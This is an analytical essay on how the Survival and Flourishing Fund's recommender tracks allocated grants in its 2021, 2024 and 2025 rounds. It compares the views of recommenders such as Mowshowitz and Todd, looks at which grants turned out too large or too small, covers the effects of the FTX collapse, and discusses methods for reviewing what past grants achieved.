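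ALLFED's next listed grant in the rounds with published accounts was $113,000 in 2024, about 12% of the sum from late 2021. Roughly $65,000 came from the Freedom Track and $49,000 from the synthetic mean recommender, while the Main and Fairness Tracks gave nothing. By then strong applicants, most of them working on AI, were competing for scarce money. That could explain the smaller grant even if no doubts about ALLFED's honesty remained.

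## How recommenders differed in the 2024 and 2025 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published how much each organisation got from each of the three tracks in 2024. Of the 80 organisations, 54, including ALLFED, got money from only one track. By the same count of the Fund's 2025 list, most recipients had support from at least two.

| Who funded it | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One track | 54 | 33 |
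| Two tracks | 20 | 46 |
| All three tracks | 3 | 9 |
| Synthetic mean recommender only | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 88 |
| At least $50,000 from each of two tracks | 6 | 25 |

In 2024, tracks that funded the same organisation often gave it very different amounts. The Freedom Track gave METR $2,000, for example, while the Main Track gave it $166,000. Only six organisations got $50,000 or more from each of two tracks. The next table shows some of the widest differences, along with two organisations that two tracks supported more evenly.

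| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,508,000 | $42,000 | $0 | $71,000 |
| MATS Research | $639,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| AI Futures Project | $71,000 | $352,000 | $0 | $82,000 |
| MIRI | $0 | $54,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Brown University AI Governance Lab | $0 | $0 | $326,000 | $0 |
| SecureBio | $134,000 | $99,000 | $0 | $22,000 |
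| Oxford China Policy Lab | $81,000 | $0 | $109,000 | $29,000 |

The Action Fund, which does political advocacy on AI safety, got 13% of the Main Track's money and about 1% of the Freedom Track's. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, got 11% of the Freedom Track's money and less than 1% of the Main Track's.

In 2024, the Main Track funded 46 organisations and the Freedom Track funded 43, with 21 funded by both. If there were 120 eligible applications and each track had picked at random, about 46 × 43 / 120 ≈ 16 organisations would have been funded by both. The actual overlap was only a little larger, so knowing that one track had funded an applicant would not have helped much in predicting whether the other had.

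The larger overlap in 2025 does not show that recommenders agreed more, because larger budgets can increase overlap even when rankings stay the same. Suppose Ana ranks three groups Aster, Birch, Cedar, and Ben ranks them Cedar, Birch, Aster. Each group can use $100,000. If Ana and Ben have $50,000 each, Ana funds Aster and Ben funds Cedar. If they have $150,000 each, they both also fund Birch. The Freedom Track had more than four times as much money in 2025 as in 2024, and the number of applications it funded rose from 43 to 71.

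### What a zero can mean

An applicant can get nothing from recommenders who think highly of it, so a zero in these lists is not necessarily a rejection. Suppose a Freedom Track recommender values a school at 9 per dollar, a training programme at 8 for its first $300,000 and 2 after that, and a journal at 5. While this recommender funds the school, the Main Track gives the programme its first $300,000. The recommender then funds the journal, because more money for the programme is now worth only 2 per dollar. The published list shows no money from the Freedom Track for the programme, although it was this recommender's second choice.

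Mowshowitz's own ratings show how common this may have been. After the round, Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, rated organisations as possible choices for outside donors. He gave his highest confidence rating to six that had received nothing from his own track:

- Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception
- Timaeus and Simplex, which study the inner workings of AI models
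- Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to decision-makers
- SaferAI and The Future Society, which work on AI standards and policy

He explained that his funds for the round were limited and that direct support for technical research was not a high enough priority, partly because other donors could easily see its value. This explanation applies to Apollo, Timaeus and Simplex. His ratings were advice to other people and may reflect things he learned later, but they make it unlikely that he thought the six were worthless.

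Some applications may have received nothing from the Main and Freedom tracks only because no recommender there looked at them. If an application had no speculation grant, a recommender had to choose to consider it. In 2024, nine organisations received funding from the Fairness Track and no other track, and the list shows no speculation grant for eight of them. Those eight received $1.87 million, or 83% of the track's money. In 2025, 20 of the 21 applications that the Fairness Track funded had a speculation grant, and another track also supported 18 of the 21. The tracks may therefore have overlapped more in 2025 partly because they were considering the same applications.

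Recommenders may also have ranked organisations lower because they expected somebody else to fund them. Habryka told Chen that the funder should watch for this, and Mowshowitz gave it as one of his reasons for marking down training programmes.

Recommenders publicly dissent from a grant much less often than they allocate an applicant nothing. Only three of the 168 recommendations in the two rounds have the asterisks that show public dissent: the Charter Cities Institute in 2024, and Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology in 2025. In each case only one track had funded the applicant. The true number of objections may be higher, because recommenders may have kept some private and cannot publicly dissent when an applicant received nothing.

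A track's total does not show how its members voted, because one enthusiast can account for all of it. Mowshowitz advised donors to fund SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, before the related group SecureBio. Yet in 2024 his track gave SecureBio $99,000 and SecureDNA $3,000. In 2025 it gave $1,002,000 to PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for new alignment researchers. This was nearly all of the money recommended for PIBBSS. Mowshowitz was still sceptical of such programmes that year and gave PIBBSS his lowest confidence rating, though he thought it a better bet than many of its rivals. Either his colleagues liked it much more than he did, or the matching formula, which covered $994,000 of the sum, had a large effect. SFF does not publish the recommenders' own curves, which would be needed to tell which.

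### Where the average sent its money

The synthetic mean recommender behaved very differently from the tracks. In 2024 it spread $1.69 million over 43 organisations.

| 2024 | Organisations funded | Average recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 46 | $256,000 |
| Fairness Track | 14 | $161,000 |
| Freedom Track | 43 | $76,000 |
| Synthetic mean recommender | 43 | $39,000 |

It funded 22 of the 23 organisations that had support from more than one track, but only 18 of the 54 that had support from one. This is the best sign in the published figures that support from several tracks reflected wider approval across the panel. It also suggests that many single-track grants depended on a few people, since one or two high scores do not raise an average of twelve scores much.

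The synthetic mean recommender gave MATS nothing, but this zero is ambiguous because its allocations take account of money from the tracks. The Main Track's $639,000 may have covered everything the average recommender thought worth funding.

In 2025 the synthetic mean recommender had twice as much money but funded only 31 applications. FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism got 42% of the money. The first two had asked for matching pledges at the lowest rate, which can greatly raise an applicant's value curve. That year's average therefore reflected the matching formula as well as the recommenders' opinions.

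### What the Freedom and Fairness tracks were for

The tracks began with different instructions, so some of their differences were intended. In its 2026 description of the Freedom Track, the Survival and Flourishing Fund worries that AI could concentrate authority in governments, companies or elsewhere, and that those who hold that authority could suppress speech, hoard resources and keep tyrannies in power. The University of Southern California's notice to faculty about the 2025 round, *(CLOSED) Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, adds privacy and private property to the liberties to protect.

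The Fairness Track's concern is that AI will concentrate wealth and power, so that a privileged few benefit while everyone bears the risks.

Both tracks are about the concentration of power, and many applicants targeted both. In 2025, applications that targeted both values received $10.71 million, compared with $3.6 million for fairness alone and $1.11 million for freedom alone. But in 2024 the two tracks had only three recipients in common, all of which received much more from the Main Track.

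In 2024 the Fairness Track gave half of its money to university groups, while the Main Track gave them almost nothing. These groups made up six of the Fairness Track's 14 recipients and included the lab at Brown and the research of Emma Pierson, a professor at Berkeley. If the separate panel was meant to reach people the usual one would miss, it did so in its first year, whatever the merits of the individual grants.

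The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) says that Main Track grants should also support fairness, freedom and many other values, and that the track has a larger budget for this reason.

### How Mowshowitz interpreted freedom

Mowshowitz writes that the organisers created his track because they worried the usual process gave freedom too little weight, especially where it involved AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information* (2026) describes the special tracks' recommenders as focused "specifically" on freedom and fairness, which is narrower than the instruction he received in 2024 to give freedom some weight. He raised the rankings of applications that made an explicit case based on freedom enough to change the final grants, but he still gave money to the causes he thought best.

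He found it hard to decide what counted as promoting freedom. One could argue that all work to prevent human extinction qualifies, since dead people have no freedom, but that work already had plenty of attention in the round. He wondered whether some technical approaches to AI safety would lead to a freer society than others, and if so, which.

A policy that seems to increase freedom can reduce it later. If a government lets dangerous people use a technology now, it may have to police everyone more harshly after a disaster. Mowshowitz thought good, light regulation of AI could protect freedom by making heavy-handed measures less likely. He also asked whether a supporter of freedom should want the United States to beat China in AI, since the Chinese Communist Party is very bad for freedom. He named Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines, as the most pro-freedom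 policy of the previous five years.

These arguments are reasonable, but they make the instruction very flexible. A recommender who thinks early regulation prevents later repression could follow it by funding a group campaigning for an AI law, while a colleague who thinks the law itself is the threat could follow it by funding the law's opponents.

The track's 2024 grants were correspondingly varied. It was the only funder of Psychosecurity Ethics, which received $38,000 for work that included meetings about keeping AI from manipulating people or violating their civil liberties. Mowshowitz was excited to help fund it because it was cheap and few people were working on the problem. The track also gave $213,000 to the Topos Institute, which does mathematics for AI alignment, and $165,000 to a nanotechnology project led by Eric Drexler, though neither has an obvious connection with freedom.

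Mowshowitz considered the AI Futures Project the strongest of the applications he most wanted to fund. Because the tracks met separately, he could not argue for it to the Main Track's six members, who had the most money to give. They might have given it more if they had heard him, or they might have told him something that lowered his opinion of it. They may also have seen that the Freedom Track was already funding it and spent their money elsewhere.

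Separating recommenders also has an advantage, because people who never meet cannot talk each other out of unusual grants, and a mistaken argument in one room does not affect the scores in another. But with only three people in the room, Mowshowitz was less likely to have a colleague who knew the subject, which helped him when it happened. For example, one recommender with a background in technical standards was impressed by the AI Standards Lab, which helps write safety standards for AI, and Mowshowitz mentions this in recommending the lab to donors. The lab got $170,000 from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track.

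The reasoning of most other panellists is known only through such remarks. Scott Alexander, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the AI podcast host Nathan Labenz do not appear to have published accounts of how they chose grants in these rounds. In a short blog notice from April 2026, archived in Scene Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, Alexander tells readers that he will help evaluate SFF applications that year. He describes freedom and fairness as part of making AI go well, alongside technical safety and policy, but does not explain how he judges applicants.

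### Todd and Mowshowitz on the same organisations

Todd and Mowshowitz both wrote about several organisations from the 2024 round, so readers can compare their reasons directly. The sums in the table are for their whole tracks and do not show what either man gave.

| Organisation | Todd's reason to consider it | Mowshowitz's view | Main | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Perhaps the leading evaluator of AI models, with computing costs growing fast | Excellent, but other donors know that | $166,000 | $2,000 |
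| MATS Research | Strong record, and could host more fellows | Very good at its work, but the field has enough programmes like it | $639,000 | $0 |
| Tarbell Fellowship | Could host more fellows | Unsure that journalists need fellowships to cover AI | $507,000 | $3,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Could host more fellows | Can talk to Republicans in their own terms | $388,000 | $66,000 |
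| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Makes small grants, often to individuals | He could fund good projects himself | $530,000 | $0 |
| Manifund | Same as above | Same as above | $90,000 | $0 |

Todd and Mowshowitz agreed about the quality of METR's work but disagreed about who would fund it. Todd pointed out that METR had not received money from Open Philanthropy recently and had only enough for the short term. Mowshowitz expected donors outside the usual AI safety circles to step in. They soon did, and he changed METR's entry in his 2024 list to say that it needed no funding.

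A year later METR was raising money again, and the Freedom Track recommended $265,000 and the Main Track $192,000. Mowshowitz was right that METR could attract other donors, though Todd's worry about how long those donors' money would last was also justified. Mowshowitz still thought METR was best suited to donors who wanted to give a lot to something easy to justify.

**Training programmes.** Todd conceded that each additional MATS fellow would probably add less than the one before, but still considered more places a reasonable use of money. Mowshowitz thought there were enough talented applicants but too few organisations able to use them well, and too few leaders and managers in particular. He would have been very interested in a strong programme that trained managers.

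He liked some efforts to bring people into the field, including the Center for Law and AI Risk, which offered academics small stipends to start working on AI safety. Universities already paid most of these academics' salaries, so a small grant could achieve a lot, and they might continue the work without further grants. The Freedom Track gave the centre $52,000 and the Main Track gave it $62,000. Among conventional programmes, he would have started with AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on a research project together. In 2025 it got $200,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the other tracks.

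By then he was somewhat less sceptical, because AI companies seemed likely to hire every strong safety researcher they could find, which made training more of them look more valuable. But he worried that the programmes might also supply companies with people who would make AI more powerful, and that new researchers would take too long to become useful. MATS again got money from the Main Track, this time $289,000, and none from the Freedom Track.

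The disagreement depends on what happens to the next fellow a donor pays for. If that person would have joined the field anyway, or cannot find a useful job in it, the money achieves little. Todd cites MATS's record and Mowshowitz its good reputation, but neither estimates how often either happens. A good record shows that past fellows did well, but is weaker evidence about people the programme would admit only if it expanded.

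Todd and Mowshowitz supported the Foundation for American Innovation for almost entirely different reasons. Todd suggested paying for more fellows in a project run by its economist Samuel Hammond. Mowshowitz had argued publicly with Hammond about AI regulation, but he valued a group that could influence Republicans, and he had private reasons to think it was effective. A reader could not tell from a sum in SFF's list that two recommenders expected quite different things from the same organisation.

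Mowshowitz decided early in the 2024 round not to fund regranters, organisations that would pass the money on, because he saw no reason to expect them to find better projects than those that had applied to SFF. He kept to this in 2025, though he considered regranters a sensible choice for donors with little time and was himself a Manifund regranter. His fellow recommenders thought highly of Thomas Larsen, who ran the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, but the Freedom Track gave that fund nothing.

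Todd thought large grantmakers easily miss new organisations, individuals and anyone who needs less than $250,000. If so, a specialist in small grants may find unusually good projects because few others are looking for them. Mowshowitz partly agreed, writing that SFF is not good at getting small amounts to individuals. SFF will not recommend a grant to an individual researcher who has no charity to receive the money.

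His argument that he could fund good projects directly therefore applies only to projects that could apply to SFF. For the rest, he would have had to compare his own weakest grant with the next small grant Larsen's fund would make. He may well have been right that the applicants in front of him were better, since he was turning away some he was eager to fund. But he decided quickly and for the whole category, and does not describe looking at what the extra small grants would have been.

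## Grants that recommenders regretted or defended, and what became of them

In 2021, when money was easier to find, the panel gave a lot of it to regranters. The Long-Term Future Fund received $1,417,000, the largest total of the round, and the EA Infrastructure Fund received $699,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together they received 22% of the money. Mowshowitz thought the Infrastructure Fund's grant was far too large, and he had accidentally helped cause it.

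Mowshowitz asked a question about the fund at one of the meetings, and the discussion clarified the situation for another recommender, who then decided to support the fund at that level. Mowshowitz accepted that the process was working as intended, though it made him feel a little sick. He thought the fund should exist and have money, but that so much for "infrastructure" was overkill and "a kind of giving up". He then partly took this back, because he considers funding individuals much better than funding organisations if someone does it well. He said he might have been wrong and would have had to look into it further.

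Mowshowitz was less critical of the Long-Term Future Fund. It had some clear successes, such as supporting the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, and most of its choices seemed reasonable to him. On reflection this worried him too, because the fund might have been choosing projects because they looked reasonable. He felt that SFF ought to find better grants itself, but perhaps could not with so few good applicants. By 2024 there were plenty of good applicants, and he called regranters "clearly wrong choices from within SFF".

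The panel also gave $885,000 to Alpenglow, a British group now called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Mowshowitz is wary of anyone who seeks access to power, but he thought Alpenglow was the best example of this. The group had good evidence that it was getting meaningful access for people who would use it well. He still thought the grant was too large, because other donors could have helped and SFF had paid more than its fair share. By 2024 he was trying to give fair shares less weight, so he might no longer fully agree with this objection.

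The centre is now a think tank that works on extreme risks from AI and biology. In 2024 Mowshowitz gave it a medium confidence rating after someone he trusted, who had experience in the British government, spoke well of it. In 2025 he lowered the rating to low. He worried that the centre was asking for too little, that it had grown large, and that Britain might not have much influence elsewhere. These later assessments don't show what the 2021 money achieved.

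### Grants that were too small

The Topos Institute, which does mathematics for AI alignment, applied late in 2021 and received $450,000. Mowshowitz was excited to find strong mathematicians working on the problems they thought mattered most, although they did not see the danger of AI quite as he did. He later regretted not giving them more. He said this happened because Topos had asked for only a reasonable amount and the default value curve shrank modest requests.

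Topos is still operating and now works with ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Mowshowitz is happy to have supported it, though he thinks its work will probably come to nothing.

In 2025 Mowshowitz gave the Effective Institutions Project less than he would have liked in hindsight. The group studies how important institutions make decisions about AI and tries to influence them. This happened because the group had asked for a matching pledge at the lowest rate, and he tried to adjust his own curve for the boost this could bring.

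Suppose a recommender divides a curve by four because they expect the software to multiply it by four. If the software only doubles it, the organisation competes at half the value the recommender intended. The true multiplier depends on how much outside money the organisation could use, so a recommender cannot determine it from the matching rate.

Mowshowitz does not say how much more he would have given. In SFF's simulation of a 2025 round with an extra $15 million, the project gained only $130,000. But the simulation used the same curves, including the one he regretted, so we can't use it to judge whether he was right.

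He is confident that the project deserved more funding, partly because of private information. He writes that the project helped improve safety practices at a major AI company, but he has promised to keep the details confidential, so outsiders cannot check his main evidence.

Todd was disappointed that SecureBio, which works on preventing engineered pandemics, received only about $250,000 in 2024. He would have been happy to see it get $1 million. He also said that Apollo Research, which has a budget in the millions, received only $250,000.

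Todd does not say that he scored SecureBio wrongly, so this is not quite a regret. To raise it to $1 million by himself, he would have had to spend another $745,000, about 38% of the average Main Track budget that year. He may have liked SecureBio and still preferred other applicants.

The next year's panel provides some support for his view. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated adding $5 million to its 2025 round, SecureBio gained $780,000, more than any other organisation. It gained only $170,000 from the next $10 million. Recommenders evidently thought SecureBio could use several hundred thousand dollars more, but that this money would be slightly less valuable than the last grants the round could afford.

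### An application whose notes disappeared

Private ARPA was a plan for a privately funded version of the American defence agency that paid for the early internet. Mowshowitz liked the idea but was not convinced the applicant could carry it out, and the panel gave it nothing. When he wrote about the round, he found his notes on it had not been saved. He worried that he had relied too much on other people's impressions and had made a mistake.

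Benjamin Reinhardt, the person behind the plan, later founded Speculative Technologies, which supports research that suits neither universities nor venture capital. Mowshowitz recommended it to donors in 2024 and 2025 with medium confidence, after someone confirmed to him that Reinhardt knew the subject. This makes the 2021 rejection look more questionable. But the rejection did not end the project, so if it was a mistake, the main harm was a delay.

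He had similar doubts about SocialMinds, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, and would have funded it if convinced that its team could do the work. He expressed no regret about not funding it.

### Grants that Mowshowitz defended in 2021

Mowshowitz was convinced by New Science, which received $500,000 to find better ways of organising scientific research. He thought researchers and institutions had largely settled into producing papers and winning grants without thinking deeply, and that this was crowding out real discovery. He wanted to pay people who might show others that doing something real was still possible.

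Mowshowitz supported the European Biostasis Foundation for the same reason, and it received $103,000. The foundation preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He liked that it was testing which preservation techniques worked. He also thought that people who expect to see the future might care more about protecting it, and he had noticed this effect in himself after signing up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation. But he admitted that he was choosing from a weak set of applicants and felt he should have been able to do better.

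Emergent Ventures India, the applicant Mowshowitz had recruited, received $115,000. It makes small grants to talented people, so it is also a regranter. Mowshowitz supported it because he thought good candidates for such grants were scarcer than money, and that Tyler Cowen was unusually good at finding them. He had more faith in Cowen's judgment than in what the EA Infrastructure Fund would do with a much larger sum, so his objection to that fund was not simply that it was a regranter.

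Together these three grants came to $718,000, slightly more than the Infrastructure Fund received alone.

All three recipients did some of what they had promised. New Science ran a summer fellowship for young life scientists in 2022 and published a long report on the workings of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The European Biostasis Foundation runs a storage facility in Switzerland. Emergent Ventures India has kept choosing new groups of grantees. Mowshowitz hoped for a revival of science and a public that cares more about the future, but these activities are weak evidence of either.

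Mowshowitz gave shorter defences of two larger grants. He thought the $498,000 for a project supporting the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was clearly worthwhile. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on "s-risks", the danger that the future will contain suffering on an enormous scale, received $1,218,000. He thought worrying about s-risks was currently more dangerous than the risks themselves, but he liked the centre's detailed plans, which included a way to limit the danger of such worrying, and he came to support the centre.

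### AI Futures Project and its scenario

In 2024 Mowshowitz was most enthusiastic about the AI Futures Project, which received $505,000 from all parts of the panel. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and given up what looked like most of his net worth to keep the right to criticise the company. Mowshowitz thought that, as a result, other OpenAI employees had also become free to speak. He wanted to support what Kokotajlo did next and to reward him for what he had already done.

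In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build systems far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. Scott Alexander, who had been on SFF's Main Track in 2024, helped write it. Mowshowitz says that the American vice president read it and took it seriously. Mowshowitz also thinks that it greatly improved the public discussion of AI, and that Kokotajlo's decision to speak out has "already paid off big".

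That is a recommender's judgment of his own favourite grant, but the scenario did reach a very large audience for a think tank report. SFF's contribution is harder to judge because the project also had private donors, and by late 2025 it had enough money for the next few years. If those donors would have paid for the scenario anyway, SFF mainly freed their money for something else.

Nobody can yet judge the scenario's timing, since 2027 has not begun. Its accuracy alone would not settle whether the grant was good, because a correct warning is useful only if somebody acts on it, and a forecast that was wrong by a few years might still have led governments to prepare in time.

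Mowshowitz was almost as keen on Eric Drexler's nanotechnology project in the same round. He was willing to gamble on someone so brilliant because he thought humanity needed to get lucky somewhere. His one reservation was that Drexler wanted to publish the technology openly. Mowshowitz thought this was fine at that stage but might have to stop if the work succeeded.

### After FTX collapsed

The 2021 panel made its decisions when cryptocurrency prices were near their peak, and Mowshowitz blamed those prices for the surplus of money. In the comments on his article, he was optimistic about Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away most of his fortune. Mowshowitz thought Bankman-Fried had the right energy and had made his money quickly "by being right rather than navigating social dynamics".

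For a while, money became even easier to find. In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year, much of it to the kinds of work SFF supports. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Mowshowitz accurately described the money available in 2021, but it did not last. In the same article, he wrote that his community probably had too much of its wealth in cryptocurrency, even for people who expected prices to rise. He did not realize that one of the donors he admired was taking customers' money.

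The collapse makes some of the grants that seemed too large look better. The panel had told a few organisations that they need not spend their money soon, and any that saved it would have had reserves when other donors disappeared. An organisation that had expanded to use up its grant would have had higher costs and fewer ways to pay them. Whether the 2021 panel was too generous therefore depends partly on what recipients did with the surplus.

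Lightcone received $880,000 in 2021, and Mowshowitz would happily have funded it if he had not been recused. FTX sued Lightcone after going bankrupt. Mowshowitz writes that the lawsuit made it very hard for Lightcone to raise money until the case was over, and that the settlement was expensive. Open Philanthropy would not fund it either. Lightcone survived and now mainly runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley. In 2025 Mowshowitz made it his top recommendation to donors, though he acknowledged his close ties to it.

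Recommenders could have kept more money back in 2021 by giving "hold" a higher value. One reader of Mowshowitz's article suggested treating "hold" as a serious decision to invest for later, when there might be better things to fund. By 2024 there were better things to fund, but donors had less to spend on them. The value of any savings would have depended on which assets the funders held. Bitcoin lost about three quarters of its value in the year before FTX failed, then passed its old peak in 2024.

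### Why results alone cannot score a decision

Mowshowitz funded Topos expecting it would probably fail, so a failure would not show that he was wrong. The same is true of many SFF grants. Suppose a panel makes 20 grants of $500,000 each, and any project that succeeds is worth $20 million. The table compares a panel whose projects each have a 5% chance of success with one whose projects each have a 2% chance.

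| | 5% chance each | 2% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a $500,000 grant | $1 million | $400,000 |
| Chance that all 20 projects fail | 36% | 67% |
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 64% | 33% |

The panel with the better projects doubles its money on average, but more than a third of the time its $10 million produces no successes. The other panel wastes money on average but has at least one success a third of the time. If an observer starts out thinking the two kinds of panel are equally likely, seeing at least one success should raise their confidence that a panel is the better kind only from 50% to 66%.

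Real successes are also hard to recognise, because when an institute meets officials before a policy change, many other people will have met them too. Mowshowitz made this point about the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, saying it was hard to tell how much of Britain's new attention to the most advanced AI models was due to any one group.

An evaluator also has to guess what would have happened without the grant. SFF might have paid for something that another donor was about to fund, as may have happened with *AI 2027*. Or its support might have persuaded other donors to consider an organisation, in which case the grant had a larger effect than the money alone.

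Mistaken rejections are the hardest mistakes to find, because SFF does not publish a list of rejected applications and nobody can see what a project that never started would have achieved. The history of Private ARPA is known only because Mowshowitz named it and Reinhardt continued the work.

A partial solution is to compare organisations that only just received a grant with similar ones that only just missed out. If the two groups did equally well afterwards, then probably either the recommenders' scores were of little use near the cut-off or the grants made little difference. SFF has the scores it would need. But the groups would be small, and the comparison would leave out the applicants that recommenders liked best.

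### Paying for work already done

Results are often easier to judge than plans, which is one reason Mowshowitz wants donors to give more "retrospective funding". He would like people who make large contributions to be able to expect a reward, as with Kokotajlo. He would also give them more freedom in their next project than its expected value alone would justify, and would not make them prove their worth every year.

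He argues that raising money is miserable, especially for the creative people who do much of the best work. It distracts them and pushes them towards projects that a funder will understand. His newsletter exists because anonymous donors gave him generous support with almost no conditions, so he has seen the benefits and has a personal interest in the argument.

The reward has to be large to encourage people to take risks. Suppose somebody puts $100,000 of unpaid work into a project with a 10% chance of success. A donor who pays only for success would have to offer $1 million for that person to break even on average. Many people could not afford to work unpaid in the hope of a prize, so donors would still have to make ordinary grants.

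Rewarding only success could also encourage reckless projects. If a project had a 10% chance of doing great good and a 10% chance of doing great harm, its founder would be rewarded for the good but face no penalty for the harm. Donors could reduce this problem by asking whether the work was a sensible risk when it began, but then they would have to judge the plan as well as the result.

When money is tight in a funding round, rewarding past work leaves less for other people's future work. This mattered less with the AI Futures Project, because Mowshowitz thought its next project was also the best use of the money. He would have faced a harder choice if Kokotajlo had earned a reward but had no promising plans.

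SFF already does something similar for its speculators, whose budgets grow when the panel later values their grants highly. But this measure reflects whether recommenders liked an applicant a few months later, and has little to do with what the applicant eventually achieved.

### What a review of past grants would involve

SFF does not seem to have published a review of how its grants turned out. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* covers new rounds, recommendations and job openings. SFF does ask donors to get in touch if they make significant gifts after reading its lists of further opportunities, so that it can learn what impact the lists have.

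*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders*, an outside assessment, praises SFF for funding most of "the really useful looking stuff". This praise is based on how promising the projects look rather than what they achieved.

In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Stein-Perlman writes that nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from year to year. Most recommenders are new and do not automatically get what professional grantmakers know about an organisation. A recommender who serves again can provide some continuity. Mowshowitz's two charity lists show how his opinions of several organisations changed.

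| Organisation | 2024 rating | 2025 rating | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment in Complex Systems | Medium | High | It published *Gradual Disempowerment* and other good work |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Medium | High | Its leader had done strong work that Mowshowitz could see |
| Transluce | Low | Medium | It had grown to 14 people and built a record |
| SaferAI | High | Low | Its leader was leaving to start a company |
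| Convergence Analysis | Medium | Low | More people were now doing similar work |

These ratings are advice to other donors and do not measure what a grant achieved. Mowshowitz also marked some organisations down slightly just because his information was old. The lists leave out organisations that failed. For example, the Center for AI Policy, which he rated highly in 2024, shut down in 2025 and does not appear in that year's edition.

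In *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* (2021), the researcher Nuño Sempere looked more systematically at what had become of the fund's early grants. He did a deliberately brief search for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged how the project had gone compared with what one might have expected. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

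| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Of the 17 grants he could judge, 11 had met or exceeded expectations. He could find very little about the recipients of the other six, which made up 36% of the money. They may have produced nothing, or they may have done useful work without putting it online. Depending on how those six grants turned out, the share of all 23 that met or exceeded expectations could be anywhere from just under half to about three quarters.

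SFF could afford to copy the method. At five hours per recipient and $100 an hour, reviewing the 80 organisations on the 2024 list would cost $40,000, or 0.2% of that round's money. Five hours is enough time for an evaluator to call an organisation and ask what it did with the grant, which would leave fewer outcomes unknown than a web search. Following up with rejected applicants too would cost more, and they would have less reason to answer.

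Mowshowitz has reservations about this kind of scoring. One reader suggested founding organisations for a single project of 6 to 18 months, closing them, and having an outside evaluator measure what they achieved. People who did well would get support more easily for their next project. Mowshowitz replied that he would be very cautious about judging people by measures they knew in advance, because they would work towards the measure. SFF could avoid some of this by announcing a review only after the money was spent, but this would work only once, because later grantees would expect a review.
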